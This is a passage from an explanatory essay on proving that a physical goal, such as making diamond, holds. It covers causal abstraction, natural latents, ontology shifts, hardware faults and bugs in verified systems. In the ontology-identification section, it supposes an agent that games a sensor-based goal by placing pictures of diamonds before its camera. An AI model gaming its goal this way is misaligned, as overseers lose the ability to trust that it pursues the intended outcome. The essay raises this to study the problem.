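On the left side, we intervene on the fine model and then coarse-grain the result. On the right side, we translate the intervention first and then apply it to the coarse model. Every coarse intervention must be the translation of at least one fine intervention. If one fine intervention extends another, its translation must extend or equal the other's translation.

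Rubenstein and colleagues use cholesterol to show what happens when no such coarse model exists. Researchers once treated total blood cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but their experiments gave conflicting results. The current consensus is that one type of cholesterol raises the risk of heart disease and another lowers it. Two diets can therefore raise total cholesterol by the same amount and have opposite effects on that risk, so "raise total cholesterol" has no single effect.

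Density has the same defect if the agent can choose what goes into the jar. Filling it with either diamond powder or graphite sets the density to 2.25. If the agent then supplies 10 joules of heat for every 12 grams of carbon, the diamond warms by about 1.6 degrees and the graphite by about 1.2. Temperature and density predicted each other well while the jars stood in the cupboard, but they don't have an exact causal model once filling and heating are permitted. The missing variable here is the type of carbon, which also determines whether the goal is met.

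The missing variable won't always be so helpful. Suppose a furnace has n heaters and m thermometers, each reading is a weighted sum of the heater settings plus noise, and one unit of power from any heater raises the sum of all the readings by the same amount, a. If the agent always sets all the heaters together, a theorem of Rubenstein and colleagues gives an exact coarse model:

average reading = (an/m) × average heater setting + noise.

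The average reading rarely determines whether the goal "no thermometer reads above 1,000 °C" is met. With ten thermometers, the average would have to be below about −146 °C to guarantee it, because nine could be at absolute zero while the tenth was above 1,000 °C.

An exact transformation does give one guarantee about an atomic goal. Every microstate whose macrostate is in G♭ satisfies G, so

P(G after intervention i) ≥ P_Y^do(ω(i))(G♭).

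The two sides are equal if every macrostate determines whether G holds. If no macrostate guarantees G, the right side is zero and the inequality gives the agent no information. Rubenstein and colleagues say they offer no criterion for choosing among exact transformations, so whoever states the goal has to choose variables that make G♭ large.

*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) shows that the definition admits pairs of models that have nothing to do with each other. If two unrelated models each have only one possible outcome, and the only permitted intervention is doing nothing, the equation holds in both directions when c sends every state of one model to the single outcome of the other. The paper's stricter definition must work for every distribution of background conditions, and every coarse state must correspond to some fine state. It also derives ω, the translation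 of the interventions, from c, so ω can't be chosen for convenience.

One of their examples describes an object by its speed, height and mass, and coarse-grains this description to the object's kinetic and potential energy. Changing the mass alone changes both energies by amounts that depend on the speed and height, so no single coarse intervention matches it. The abstraction works if the agent may only set all three quantities together. Beckers and Halpern expected the most useful abstractions to build each coarse variable from its own separate group of fine ones. They conjectured that their strongest general definition always leads to this form, given a few technical conditions. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) describes abstractions that meet that definition but lack the separate groups.

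The choice of c needs limits too. Researchers use causal abstraction to test whether a neural network carries out a particular algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that if the map from network to algorithm may be any function, then under fairly weak assumptions every network matches every algorithm perfectly. In experiments, flexible maps reached more than 80% accuracy on networks with random weights. A sufficiently complicated map can carry out the algorithm itself. An agent that relies on thermometers and scales is partly protected from this problem because its instruments fix c in advance.

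### Natural latents

A *latent variable* is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent can be sure that its latent variable will also be present in another agent's model. They call the agents Alice and Bob. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world, such as two distant pieces of a gas. A latent Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

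- *Mediation*: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ), so that once Λ is known, neither part gives further information about the other.
- *Redundancy*: H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H is the uncertainty that remains, in bits. Either part is enough to work out Λ.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium nearly meets both conditions. Any large enough piece of the gas gives a precise estimate of it, and distant pieces share almost no other information.

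The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and that each agent's latent satisfies mediation. Under these assumptions, Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses, if and only if hers is natural.

To prove this, first suppose Alice's latent is natural, so it equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). Given Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Since they are also always equal, they must be constant once Bob's latent is fixed, which means Bob's latent determines Alice's. Conversely, suppose Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's. Bob can choose X₁ as his latent because it trivially satisfies mediation, so Alice's must be a function of X₁. By the same argument, it must also be a function of X₂.

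The result also holds approximately if mediation fails by at most ε₁ bits and redundancy by at most ε₂. The uncertainty about Alice's latent given Bob's is then at most ε₁ + 2ε₂. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin of unknown bias, where Alice's latent is the majority outcome and Bob's is the bias. The batches usually have the same majority, so either one almost determines it. Here ε₁ is zero and ε₂ is 0.058 bits, so someone who knows the bias is uncertain about the majority by at most 0.12 bits.

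For a yes-or-no variable, a bound of 0.12 bits allows the best guess to be wrong up to 6% of the time. To guarantee an error rate of at most one in a million this way, the bound would have to be two millionths of a bit. A verifier would need to include this error in its estimate of the chance of failure.

The theorem takes no goal as input, so it doesn't guarantee that a natural latent determines whether G holds. For two distant pieces of a crystal, the lattice type is a good candidate for a natural latent, because we can learn it from either piece. A pocket of graphite inside one piece is not, because we can't detect it by examining the other. If the pocket is large enough to make G false, judging G by the lattice type of the crystal as a whole would give the wrong answer.

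The vacancy rate is more useful. Suppose every site in a pure carbon lattice had the same independent chance of being empty, say 0.001. In a cubic centimetre, the actual fraction of empty sites would typically differ from that rate by less than one part in ten billion, so a single piece would be enough to estimate the rate very precisely. By the earlier bound, at least 99.5% of the atoms would then have four carbon neighbours in nearly every microstate. But this conclusion depends on the vacancies being independent, which the theorem doesn't establish.

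Not every system has a natural latent. An exact one exists only if some quantity that each part determines on its own accounts for everything the two parts have in common. A goal defined by a natural latent can carry over to a new model. If Bob's model is Alice's later theory and meets the theorem's assumptions, the old goal is still a function of the new variables, although someone has to find that function.

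### When the atoms are not fundamental

A change of theory could leave the goal without a meaning. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes an agent with enormous computing power that considers only universes made of classical atoms, as physicists imagined them around 1900. For each action, the agent calculates how much diamond each such universe would contain, then chooses the action with the highest expected amount.

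Suppose this agent then sees the results of quantum experiments. It can't conclude that atoms consist of something else, because none of its hypotheses allow that. The simplest hypothesis that still fits is a universe of classical atoms containing a giant computer, also made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's camera. The agent would try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside that computer. It would give no value to the diamond in our world, and its proofs, even if valid, would be about a universe that doesn't exist.

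Defining the goal by the agent's sensor readings would avoid this, since the readings keep their meaning when the theory changes, but an agent that wants its camera to show diamonds can put pictures of diamonds in front of it. Arbital therefore poses the *utility rebinding* problem, which is to find a rule that gives the goal a sensible meaning in the new theory.

For G, we can do the rebinding by hand. A quantum state assigns a probability to every arrangement of the nuclei, and G depends only on that arrangement, so we can replace "G is true" with the total probability of the arrangements that satisfy G. This is a number between 0 and 1, so a yes-or-no goal also needs a threshold. The method works because G doesn't depend on velocities. Quantum mechanics gives no joint probability for an atom's exact position and exact velocity, so a goal that depended on both would need a different method.

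People who know both theories devised this solution. An agent that replaces its own theory would need a general rule, and it may need one long before it discovers new physics. Arbital points out that a realistic agent would use a map with several levels, thinking about wings when it designs an aircraft and about atoms when it does chemistry. At any time it might find a more efficient way to represent diamond, and its goal would have to carry over to the new representation.

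A commenter on the entry objects that the problem comes partly from the diamond example, which tempts people to write a model of the world by hand and point to the diamond in it. If an agent instead learned what a word refers to, the same learning process could update the reference when the agent's model of physics changed. The commenter still thinks that getting agents to care about the outside world is a real problem. The objection matters less for the kind of verifier Fallenstein and Soares describe, because a formal proof needs an explicit definition of the goal in whatever model it uses.

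### Maps with several levels

The Arbital entry also says that nobody had yet proposed a formalism for doing probability theory with multi-level maps, even for an agent with unlimited computing power. The entry dates from 2016 at the latest, and several candidates have appeared since. Causal abstraction relates two levels that somebody has already modelled. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) puts every level into one probability space built from independent factors. Atomic positions and density are both functions on this space, so the model can include variables that completely determine others, as positions determine density. The paper presents this framework as an alternative to causal graphs, which work well when the relevant variables are known and at the same level.

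Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* extends the idea behind natural latents. It allows a separate latent for each group of observations, instead of one latent that every observation shares. In a diamond made of many crystal grains, for instance, one latent could hold the temperature of the whole object and another the orientation of a single grain, which only the pieces of that grain share.

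Abram Demski's review, *Condensation*, compares the latents to notebooks at an information desk. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer, and a clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any question a visitor asks. A good set of notebooks minimizes the text the clerk must fetch, whichever questions the visitor asks, so information that helps to answer several questions belongs in one notebook tagged with all of them.

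Eisenstat proved that two people who organise the same questions perfectly arrive at equivalent concepts, or latents, as long as we count each latent together with the more widely shared ones above it. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* derives, as a special case, Wentworth and Lorell's result that two natural latents determine each other.

Condensation lets us include the goal from the start. Demski suggests treating the given variables as the questions we care about, so we can make "does G hold?" one of them. The latents must then settle it, because the definition requires them to determine every given variable exactly. However, a separate latent could just store the answer, which wouldn't help an agent measure or predict it.

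None of these proposals fully meets the requirement set out on Arbital for a prior probability over maps with at least two levels, which the agent could update on evidence while leaving most of the lower level unspecified. For one fixed goal and one fixed coarse-graining map, the lower bound on P(G) partly meets this requirement, since calculating the probability of G♭ doesn't require a list of atoms. The bound doesn't specify what the agent should do when the fine model itself changes.

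### De Blanc's corridor

Peter de Blanc published a candidate formula for rebinding a goal in small models several years before Arbital said that nobody had one. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) credits him with first defining the problem. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent with an old model, O₀, and a new one, O₁, each with a finite number of hidden states. In each model, a matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving between states under action x, and a matrix A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state.

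De Blanc looks for a *stochastic map* φ, which sends each new state to a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is the average of the old utility function U over that distribution. He also looks for a map in the other direction, which he writes φ⁻¹, although it needn't be a true inverse.

The two maps should make each model a good simulator of the other, as in a bisimulation. To predict what an action does in the new model, for example, we can translate the state into the old model, apply the action there, and translate the result back. De Blanc measures the errors by Kullback–Leibler divergence,

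D(P ‖ Q) = sum of P(s) log(P(s)/Q(s)) over all outcomes s,

where P is the true distribution and Q the translated prediction. For two matrices, he adds up the divergences of their columns. The best maps minimise

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

The printed formula has an extra map in each of its two sensor terms, so the matrix sizes don't match. The version here follows his description in words.

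In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places, A to D from left to right. It can move left or right, and stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. Its sensors show whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places, 1 to 5.

De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. Several runs stopped at solutions that no small change could improve but that were not the best. The best of ten runs gave this φ:

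| Old place | From 1 | From 2 | From 3 | From 4 | From 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the other direction, φ⁻¹ sends A to 1 and D to 5. It sends B to 2 with probability 0.715 and to 3 with probability 0.270. It sends C to 4 with probability 0.715 and to 3 with probability 0.283. The remaining probability for B and C goes to place 1.

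The old utility is 1 at D and 0 elsewhere, so the bottom row of the table gives new utilities of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. The agent should stand at the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. This result follows from the sensor readings. If φ sent place 5 to C, the old model would predict a reading of "neither end", which place 5 never gives, and the penalty would be infinite.

The movements determine the even split of the middle place. Every movement in the corridor has only one possible outcome, so each divergence is −log of the probability that the translated prediction gives to that outcome. Let φ send place 3 to B with probability p and to C with probability 1 − p.

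1. Moving left from place 3 leads to place 2. In the old model, moving left from C leads to B, which φ⁻¹ sends to place 2 with probability 0.715. Moving left from B leads to A, which φ⁻¹ never sends to place 2. So the translated prediction gives the true outcome a probability of 0.715(1 − p).
2. Moving right from place 3 leads to place 4. By the same reasoning, the prediction gives this outcome a probability of 0.715p.
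3. The total penalty for the two moves is −log(0.715(1 − p)) − log(0.715p). It is smallest when p(1 − p) is largest, which is at p = 1/2.

If φ sent place 3 entirely to B or entirely to C, one of the two moves would have an infinite penalty. The terms for simulating the old model with the new one are also smallest when p is close to one half.

The split matters for goals that involve the middle of the corridor. If the old goal was to stand in the left half, at A or B, the new utilities are 1, 1, 0.503, 0 and 0. The goal was true or false at each of the old places, but it is now about half true at place 3. A verifier that needs a predicate would need a threshold, which the method doesn't provide.

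The maps also lose information. De Blanc observes that mapping a state to the other model and back nearly recovers it. This holds for the ends, but the middle place returns to itself with probability only 0.276. Moving left from place 4 always leads to place 3, but the translated prediction gives that outcome a probability of only 0.270. The two models simulate each other rather badly, but the goal still carried over because the sensors can identify the right end.

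A goal that the sensors can't identify is less secure. De Blanc requires the map to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on their states' labels. Suppose both models contain a jar of diamond powder and a jar of graphite, and the agent can only wait and read the temperature and density. Diamond and graphite then behave identically in both models. A map that swaps them scores the same as one that matches them correctly, so "have diamond" could turn into "have graphite". If the agent could also heat the jars, the two maps would score differently, because the materials warm by different amounts.

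De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It covers only finite models with the same sensors, actions and time-step length, and he says it isn't practical for large ones. Even for two versions of the toy crystal, the matrix φ would have 2^100 columns. He leaves continuous models, and efficient ways to match larger structured models, to later work.

He also questions the distinction between not knowing which model is correct and not knowing which state the world is in. An agent could instead have one large model in which only some states have utilities, and generalise from those to the rest. The agent would still need a rule for generalising, and several rules could agree on every state whose utility is already known.

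## Digital hardware as a physical abstraction built to hold

Proving something about a diamond requires finding suitable coarse variables. Computer engineers had an easier task because they chose their coarse variables, the bits, in advance and then arranged matter to fit them. Proofs about programs now apply to real machines so reliably that Fallenstein and Soares could assume that memory cells take the values a program gives them. The assumption still fails occasionally, for several different physical reasons.

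### From voltages to bits

MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Digital Abstraction*, a lecture on computer design, begins with an analog circuit. A voltage between 0 and 1 volts represents the brightness of a point in a picture and passes through a series of blocks that should copy it. Each block introduces a small error, which the next block cannot correct because the wrong voltage is also a valid one, for a slightly different picture. If each block can be off by 0.05 volts, the error after twenty blocks can be as large as the whole range.

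A digital circuit uses only two values and leaves a gap between them. The lecture works out these limits for an inverter, a gate that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0:

| Bit | Voltage a gate may send | Voltage a gate must accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | at most 0.5 volts | at most 1 volt |
| 1 | at least 3.5 volts | at least 3 volts |

The half-volt difference in each row is the *noise margin*. Inputs between 1 and 3 volts are in the *forbidden zone*, where the gate may output anything.

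Suppose an inverter sends a 0 at 0.5 volts and noise raises it to 0.9. The next inverter must still treat it as a 0, so it sends at least 3.5 volts. If noise lowers that to 3.1, the third inverter must still treat it as a 1, so it sends at most 0.5 volts, and neither error remains. By induction, a chain of any length gives the right answer as long as the noise on each wire stays within half a volt. A gate with a valid input removes all of the old error, whereas the furnace in the earlier example removed only a tenth of it each minute.

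This *restoration* requires amplification. While the input rises by 2 volts across the forbidden zone, the output must fall by at least 3, so somewhere in that range the output has to change faster than the input. Resistors, capacitors and inductors can't do this by themselves, but transistors can do it using energy from the power supply.

Restoration also takes time, and a wire changing from 0 to 1 has to cross the forbidden zone. Designers therefore add up the longest delays along the slowest path and set the clock period to at least that total. If the path has ten gates that take up to 20 picoseconds each, and the memory cell at the end needs another 50, the clock can tick every 250 picoseconds, or four billion times a second. The coarse law relates the circuit's state at one tick to its state at the next, but doesn't hold between ticks.

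So the coarse-graining map from voltages to bits covers only the microstates in which every sampled voltage is outside the forbidden zone. If the machine starts in one of these microstates, and noise and delays stay within their limits, it will be in another at the next clock tick, with the bits that logic predicts. Engineers need to establish this only for each type of gate. The lecture shows that any circuit of such gates has the same property if every input connects to one output or a constant voltage, and no path loops back to its start. Memory cells allow loops because the clock breaks them into separate steps.

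When one chip drives another, its output voltages have to fall within the ranges the other accepts. All About Circuits, an electronics website, gives the figures for TTL, a long-established family of chips. TTL gates send a 0 at no more than 0.5 volts and accept up to 0.8, and they send a 1 at no less than 2.7 volts and accept anything above 2, so the margins are 0.3 volts for a 0 and 0.7 volts for a 1. The NASA Office of Logic Design describes a radiation-hardened chip whose clock input needs 3.5 volts to register a 1, but many newer chips can't send more than 3.3 volts. If one of them drives that input, the margin is minus 0.2 volts, and a valid 1 falls in the forbidden zone even without noise.

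### What the margins cost

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff acknowledge in a footnote to their paper on tiling agents that a chip has crisp states because engineers arranged for it to have them, which takes energy. A rough calculation shows how far this energy exceeds thermal noise. Suppose a short wire has a capacitance C of one femtofarad (10^-15 farads) and switches between 0 and V = 0.7 volts. Each switch turns ½CV², about 2.5 × 10^-16 joules, into heat. This is about 60,000 times kT, the typical scale of random thermal energy, at room temperature.

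Thermal noise on the wire has a standard deviation of √(kT/C), or about 2 millivolts. If the noise margin is 0.2 volts, a fluctuation has to reach nearly 100 standard deviations to cause an error, and the chance of that at any moment is below 10^-2000. Cutting every voltage to a tenth would save 99% of the energy but reduce the margin to less than ten standard deviations. On a chip with 10^10 wires and a fresh fluctuation every ten picoseconds, noise would then exceed the margin two or three times a minute, even if the transistors still worked at such low voltages. Real margins must also cover interference between wires and dips in the power supply, which are often larger than thermal noise.

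### When a signal arrives at the wrong moment

The clock protects only signals that are synchronized with it. A key press, or a message from a chip with its own clock, can arrive just as a memory cell is sampling and leave the cell halfway between 0 and 1. Engineers call this *metastability*. The cell is like a ball balanced on top of a hill, unlike metastable diamond, which an energy barrier holds in place.

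Lamport (1984), in *Buridan's Principle*, argues that no design can rule this out. The name comes from a donkey that starves halfway between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. For a memory cell, the argument goes like this:

1. Let A(x) be the cell's voltage at some deadline, if the signal arrives at time x.
2. A signal that arrives early enough gives a 1, and one that arrives late enough gives a 0.
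3. The voltage depends continuously on x, so some arrival times in between leave it in the forbidden zone at the deadline.

Moving the deadline changes which arrival times cause trouble but never removes them all. A second circuit that detects indecision doesn't help, because it must also make a yes-or-no decision about a continuous voltage. Random noise is as likely to push the cell into balance as out of it. *Metastability-Containing Circuits* (2016) credits Leonard Marino with a related 1981 result that no digital circuit can reliably avoid, resolve or detect metastability.

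The assumption that breaks here is that every signal has settled before the clock samples it. Engineers can't restore it completely, but they can make violations extremely rare by waiting. Ginosar (2011), in *Metastability and Synchronizers*, explains that the cell's distance from the balance point grows as e^(t/τ), where τ is often about as long as the delay of one gate. The same kind of exponential growth ruins forecasts of a gas, but here it is useful, because it pushes the voltage out of the forbidden zone. The chance that a metastable cell is still undecided after time S is e^(−S/τ), so the average time between failures is

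e^(S/τ)/(W × F × D),

where W is the short window in which a change causes metastability, F the clock rate and D the rate at which the signal changes.

In Ginosar's example, the clock ticks a billion times a second, the signal changes 100 million times a second and W is 20 picoseconds. The cell becomes metastable two million times a second. But if τ is 10 picoseconds and the circuit waits one clock cycle, failures are 4 × 10^29 years apart. Low voltage and high temperature can raise τ to 100 picoseconds and W to 200. With those values, the formula gives less than two minutes between failures, even if the signal changes only a thousand times a second. Waiting two more cycles raises this to more than a thousand years.

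Ginosar also describes a spacecraft whose power supply burned out during prelaunch tests. Two circuits had separately sampled the same outside signal and settled on different values. The resulting combination of bits, which the designers had never intended, turned on too many units at once.

Another approach lets metastability in but stops it from spreading. For example, a switch that chooses between two inputs can output a 1 if both inputs are 1, even while the choice is undecided. According to *Metastability-Containing Turing Machines* (2026), every circuit without memory has a version that limits metastability in this way. The general method for building these versions can make circuits exponentially larger, though for some tasks the safer circuit is as small and fast as an ordinary one.

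Lamport's argument applies to any instrument that must turn a continuous reading into a yes or no by a deadline, including one that checks whether a crystal's vacancy fraction is below 0.002. A safety margin can make both answers acceptable near the threshold, but it doesn't guarantee that the instrument will produce either answer by the deadline.

### Particles that flip bits

Cosmic rays create neutrons in the atmosphere. When a neutron hits an atomic nucleus in a chip, the fragments release a burst of charge that can flip a stored bit. The burst can be larger than the disturbances the cell's margin was meant to cover. IBM estimated in the 1990s that 256 megabytes of memory would have about one such error a month. Neutrons are several hundred times more common at airliner altitudes than at sea level.

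In a 2003 election in Schaerbeek, Belgium, a voting computer gave one candidate 4,096 votes too many. That is 2^12, the error a single flipped bit would cause. Nobody found a fault in the software, and the usual explanation is a cosmic ray. In November 2025 Airbus ordered changes to about 6,000 A320-family aircraft after one pitched down in flight, because intense solar radiation might have corrupted flight-control data. A proof that a program has no run-time errors can't rule out such corruption, because it assumes that memory keeps the values the program stores.

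Engineers restore the assumption by storing extra bits. A common code adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data and can correct any single flip and detect any two. At IBM's rate, if the computer checks and corrects its memory once a month, two flips would hit the same 64-bit word about once in five million years. This calculation assumes flips are independent, but one particle can flip several neighbouring cells, so designers spread the bits of each word across the chip.

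### Memory cells that disturb one another

DRAM, the main memory in most computers, stores each bit as charge on a capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the computer reads and rewrites every row of cells about every 64 milliseconds. This *refresh* is another form of restoration. It works only if nothing drains the cells faster than the designers expected, so using one row must not change the data in the others.

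Modern chips violate this condition. *ColumnKeeper* (2026) lists three known effects. In RowHammer, opening a row many times flips bits in nearby rows. In RowPress, keeping a row open for a long time flips them. Yüksel, Olgun and colleagues (2025) reported the third effect in *ColumnDisturb*. It acts through the wires that connect cells in the same column and can affect up to 3,072 rows at once. In one of the memory modules they tested, bits flipped within 63.6 milliseconds, just inside the standard refresh interval.

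These problems get worse as manufacturers make cells smaller and pack them more tightly. Yüksel and colleagues note that chips from 2018–2020 can have RowHammer bit flips after about a tenth as many row openings as chips from 2012–2013. They estimate that refreshing all of memory often enough to prevent ColumnDisturb would reduce a system's throughput by 42% and raise its energy use by 67.5%. Refreshing only the vulnerable rows would avoid roughly 70% of both the lost throughput and the added energy use.

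Most defences against RowHammer refresh a row before its neighbours have been opened too many times, so they need to know how many openings can cause an error. This threshold changes unpredictably. *Variable Read Disturbance* (2025) reports that a row's lowest threshold can first appear after 94,467 measurements, so the lowest value anyone has measured is not a sound lower bound. In *HARE*, Bostancı, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) tested 180 chips and simulated systems that measure the threshold only once. In 99.9% of these systems, an error occurred that the chip's own correction couldn't fix, after 8.5 minutes on average. With a 20% safety margin, 66.8% of systems still had such an error, and making errors negligible required halving the measured threshold.

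Olgun, Bostancı and colleagues (2026) tested 212 chips and reported much milder figures in *An Empirical Framework for Quantifying DRAM Read-Disturbance-Induced System Failure Probability (QRD)*. In their model, a system that measures the threshold once and corrects single flips has an uncorrectable error every 14,200 to 102,000 hours, depending on the module. Checking memory about every 65 hours, and giving a very large margin to any row that has already failed, raised the worst-case time between errors to 18.4 million hours, or about 2,100 years. A data centre with 100,000 such modules would still have an error about every eight days.

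Two overlapping groups of researchers get average times of 8.5 minutes and at least 14,200 hours for systems that measure once, a 100,000-fold difference. Bostancı and colleagues tested their chips at 80 °C with the most damaging data patterns, while Olgun and colleagues mostly used 50 °C and a single pattern. These differences may not explain the whole gap. A verifier can't take the failure probability of a particular computer from either study.

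### What the bits leave out

Two computations can produce the same bits while taking different amounts of time or power. In 1996 the cryptographer Paul Kocher showed that the time a device takes to use a secret key can reveal the key. Three years later he, Joshua Jaffe and Benjamin Jun showed the same for power consumption.

Meltdown, a flaw that researchers disclosed in 2018, let programs on many processors learn the contents of memory they had no permission to read. The processors discarded the forbidden values, as their specifications required, but the values had already affected how fast later operations ran. Moritz Lipp and colleagues measured leaks of up to 503 kilobytes a second.

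The bits were correct in all of these cases, but the assumption that an observer sees only the bits was false. A proof of secrecy has to account for everything the observer can measure. Programmers can add time to the model by requiring that a program's running time never depend on a secret, but the proof then relies on the manufacturer's description of how long each operation takes. Leakage does no direct harm to a goal about the final state of a system, such as G.

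### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Even on hardware that works perfectly, a proof about a program depends on a description of everything the program interacts with. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined the accuracy of such descriptions for IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of data on several machines and have machine-checked proofs. IronFleet's proof uses refinement.

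Fonseca and colleagues read the code and specifications, and ran the systems while a test tool duplicated and reordered network messages and caused disk errors. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the others. They reported the bugs to the developers, who confirmed the problems, though IronFleet's developers disputed that one of them was a bug. There were 16 in all:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
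|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's did not require the server to carry out each request exactly once |
| Verification tools | 3 | When the prover crashed, IronFleet's build tool reported that the program had passed |
| Code between the verified program and the network or disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old copy of the data before it had safely saved the new one |

The disputed bug was that IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request only once. The server did so anyway, but Fonseca and colleagues disabled this behavior by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification.

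One of the eleven bugs in the last row crashed a function that Verdi's tools had generated from verified code. The function ran out of memory when another machine fell more than 500,000 requests behind. Its logic was correct, but the proof did not cover its memory use.

Fonseca and colleagues studied three verified prototypes for more than eight months and found no mistakes in the protocols that the proofs covered, which are the rules the machines follow to agree on their data. These rules are known to be hard to get right. A sample of 555 bug reports from four unverified systems over one year included 12 protocol bugs, although the systems are too different to compare the numbers directly. The study was small and may have missed bugs, but it is good evidence that the proofs worked where they applied.

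The interface code, specifications and auxiliary tools that contained the bugs were usually only a few hundred lines long, which made it practical to test them directly. The test kit that Fonseca and colleagues built can detect 13 of the 16 bugs. In a diamond reactor, nearly everything is on the unverified side of the interface. The build tool's mistake also matters for a suggester-verifier agent, which must treat a crash of its verifier as a rejection.

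### Can other machines have design rules?

Omohundro replies to sceptics of physical proof that chip makers already get strong guarantees from complicated physics. They write *design rules*, such as minimum widths for wires and minimum gaps between them, and chips that follow the rules behave as the digital model predicts. He thinks other kinds of engineering can do the same. To address disturbance in memory chips, he suggests formally modelling the chip's electromagnetic and material physics. Engineers might use the model to identify every harmful pattern of memory use, then translate programs into equivalent ones that provably avoid those patterns.

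Chips are strong evidence for part of this argument. Their designers follow rules that exclude most of what silicon can do, so that they can reason about billions of transistors as if each were a switch. A program that searches for circuits without these rules can find ones that depend on physical effects outside the digital model.

But manufacturers base design rules largely on measurement. They make test structures, see which ones fail and add a margin. The rules are therefore premises that manufacturers have checked on a particular production line, and they cover the kinds of failure that people knew to look for. Memory makers also had design rules, yet they sold chips vulnerable to ColumnDisturb before anyone had reported it.

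Omohundro also argues that if attackers can reach a system only through its digital inputs, proofs about the software are enough. Memory disturbance is a counterexample, because a program can cause it using only operations that are harmless in the digital model. He recognizes this problem and therefore wants a physical model of memory.

Work on such a model has advanced quickly. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) found a basic mismatch between the leading simulations and real chips. When the rows on both sides of a cell are active, the simulations mainly turned ones into zeros and suppressed flips from zero to one. Real chips showed both kinds of flip, and the zero-to-one flips appeared first. To match the chips, the simulations had to include the different distances of the two neighbouring wires from the cell and the uneven distribution of tiny defects that trap electrons.

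In *A Principled Architecture-Level Error Model*, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) then built a simpler model based on these mechanisms. For each memory module, they fitted the model to 72 measurements and tested it on 178 new ones. Across 24 modules, 94.4% of the predictions were within 15% of the measured value. The model was about as accurate for patterns of use and timings outside the fitted range.

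A model this accurate helps engineers choose margins, but it doesn't yet support the proofs Omohundro has in mind. About one prediction in eighteen was off by more than 15%, and there is no proved limit on the error. The model also has to be fitted to each module, and the module's threshold then drifts. Design rules can make a physical system predictable enough for proofs to be useful, if its makers can leave wide margins and keep testing the assumptions.

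### What a diamond process would need

Growing diamond already involves some restoration, because the hydrogen atoms that remove graphite from the surface can also remove some misplaced carbon before the next layer covers it. Like restoration in a logic gate, this needs a steady supply of energy, which splits hydrogen molecules into atoms. Other faults survive, such as dislocations (lines along which the lattice is misaligned), which often continue from the seed crystal through every new layer.

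A crystal one centimetre thick has about 110 million atomic layers, so it matters whether each layer copies all the faults beneath it or only some. Suppose each layer adds faults at one site in 10^10 and copies a share r of the faults beneath it. If r is 0.9, the fault fraction levels off at one in a billion, but if r is 1, it keeps growing and reaches about 1% at the top, with an average of about 0.56%. If each fault counts as a vacancy, the bound 1 − 5v for that average guarantees only 97% and no longer proves G. A process designed to make G provable would need growth conditions that keep r below 1 for every kind of fault that matters, or a seed without the faults that the layers copy.

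The steps of the process would also need compatible input and output limits, as logic gates do. A growth step might accept any seed with a fault fraction of up to 0.001 and deliver crystals with at most 0.0005, which leaves 0.0005 for damage during cutting and handling before the crystal serves as the next seed. This output limit would have to be proved for every acceptable seed. A computer can read each bit almost instantly, but X-ray diffraction gives only averages, so crystals are harder to check. Repairing faults deep inside a crystal usually means heating it, which brings it closer to turning into graphite.

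Isolation may be the hardest condition to meet. Engineers can verify one gate and reuse the result because the gate's neighbours affect it only through its inputs and a limited amount of noise. But all the sites on a growing crystal share the same gas and heater, so an air leak or a failed heater can spoil them all. Averaging over 10^23 atoms does not protect against such a fault. The reactor would need seals, sensors and a rule for stopping growth when a reading leaves its permitted range, and each of these has its own failure rate.

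Repetition makes only some of these measurements easier. Every crystal involves more than 10^23 atoms joining the lattice, so the average rate of common faults is easy to estimate. But a reactor that takes three weeks per crystal completes only about 17 runs a year, too few to reliably measure a failure that spoils one run in a thousand. G does tolerate far more damage than a computer does. One wrong bit can crash a program, but a crystal still satisfies G if one atom in a hundred is out of place or has the wrong neighbours.

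## Plans selected because they pass the coarse check

People who grow diamond choose among a few familiar procedures. A suggester might search a billion plans and submit only one that passes the verifier's coarse check. This does no harm if the coarse model is sound and its assumptions are true. In that case, for every plan a,

if a passes the check, G(Φ_a(x)) is true for every microstate x compatible with the observation.

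The statement covers all plans, so it covers the submitted one no matter how many others the suggester tried first. Similarly, a valid proof establishes a theorem even if the mathematician discarded a thousand faulty proofs before finding it.

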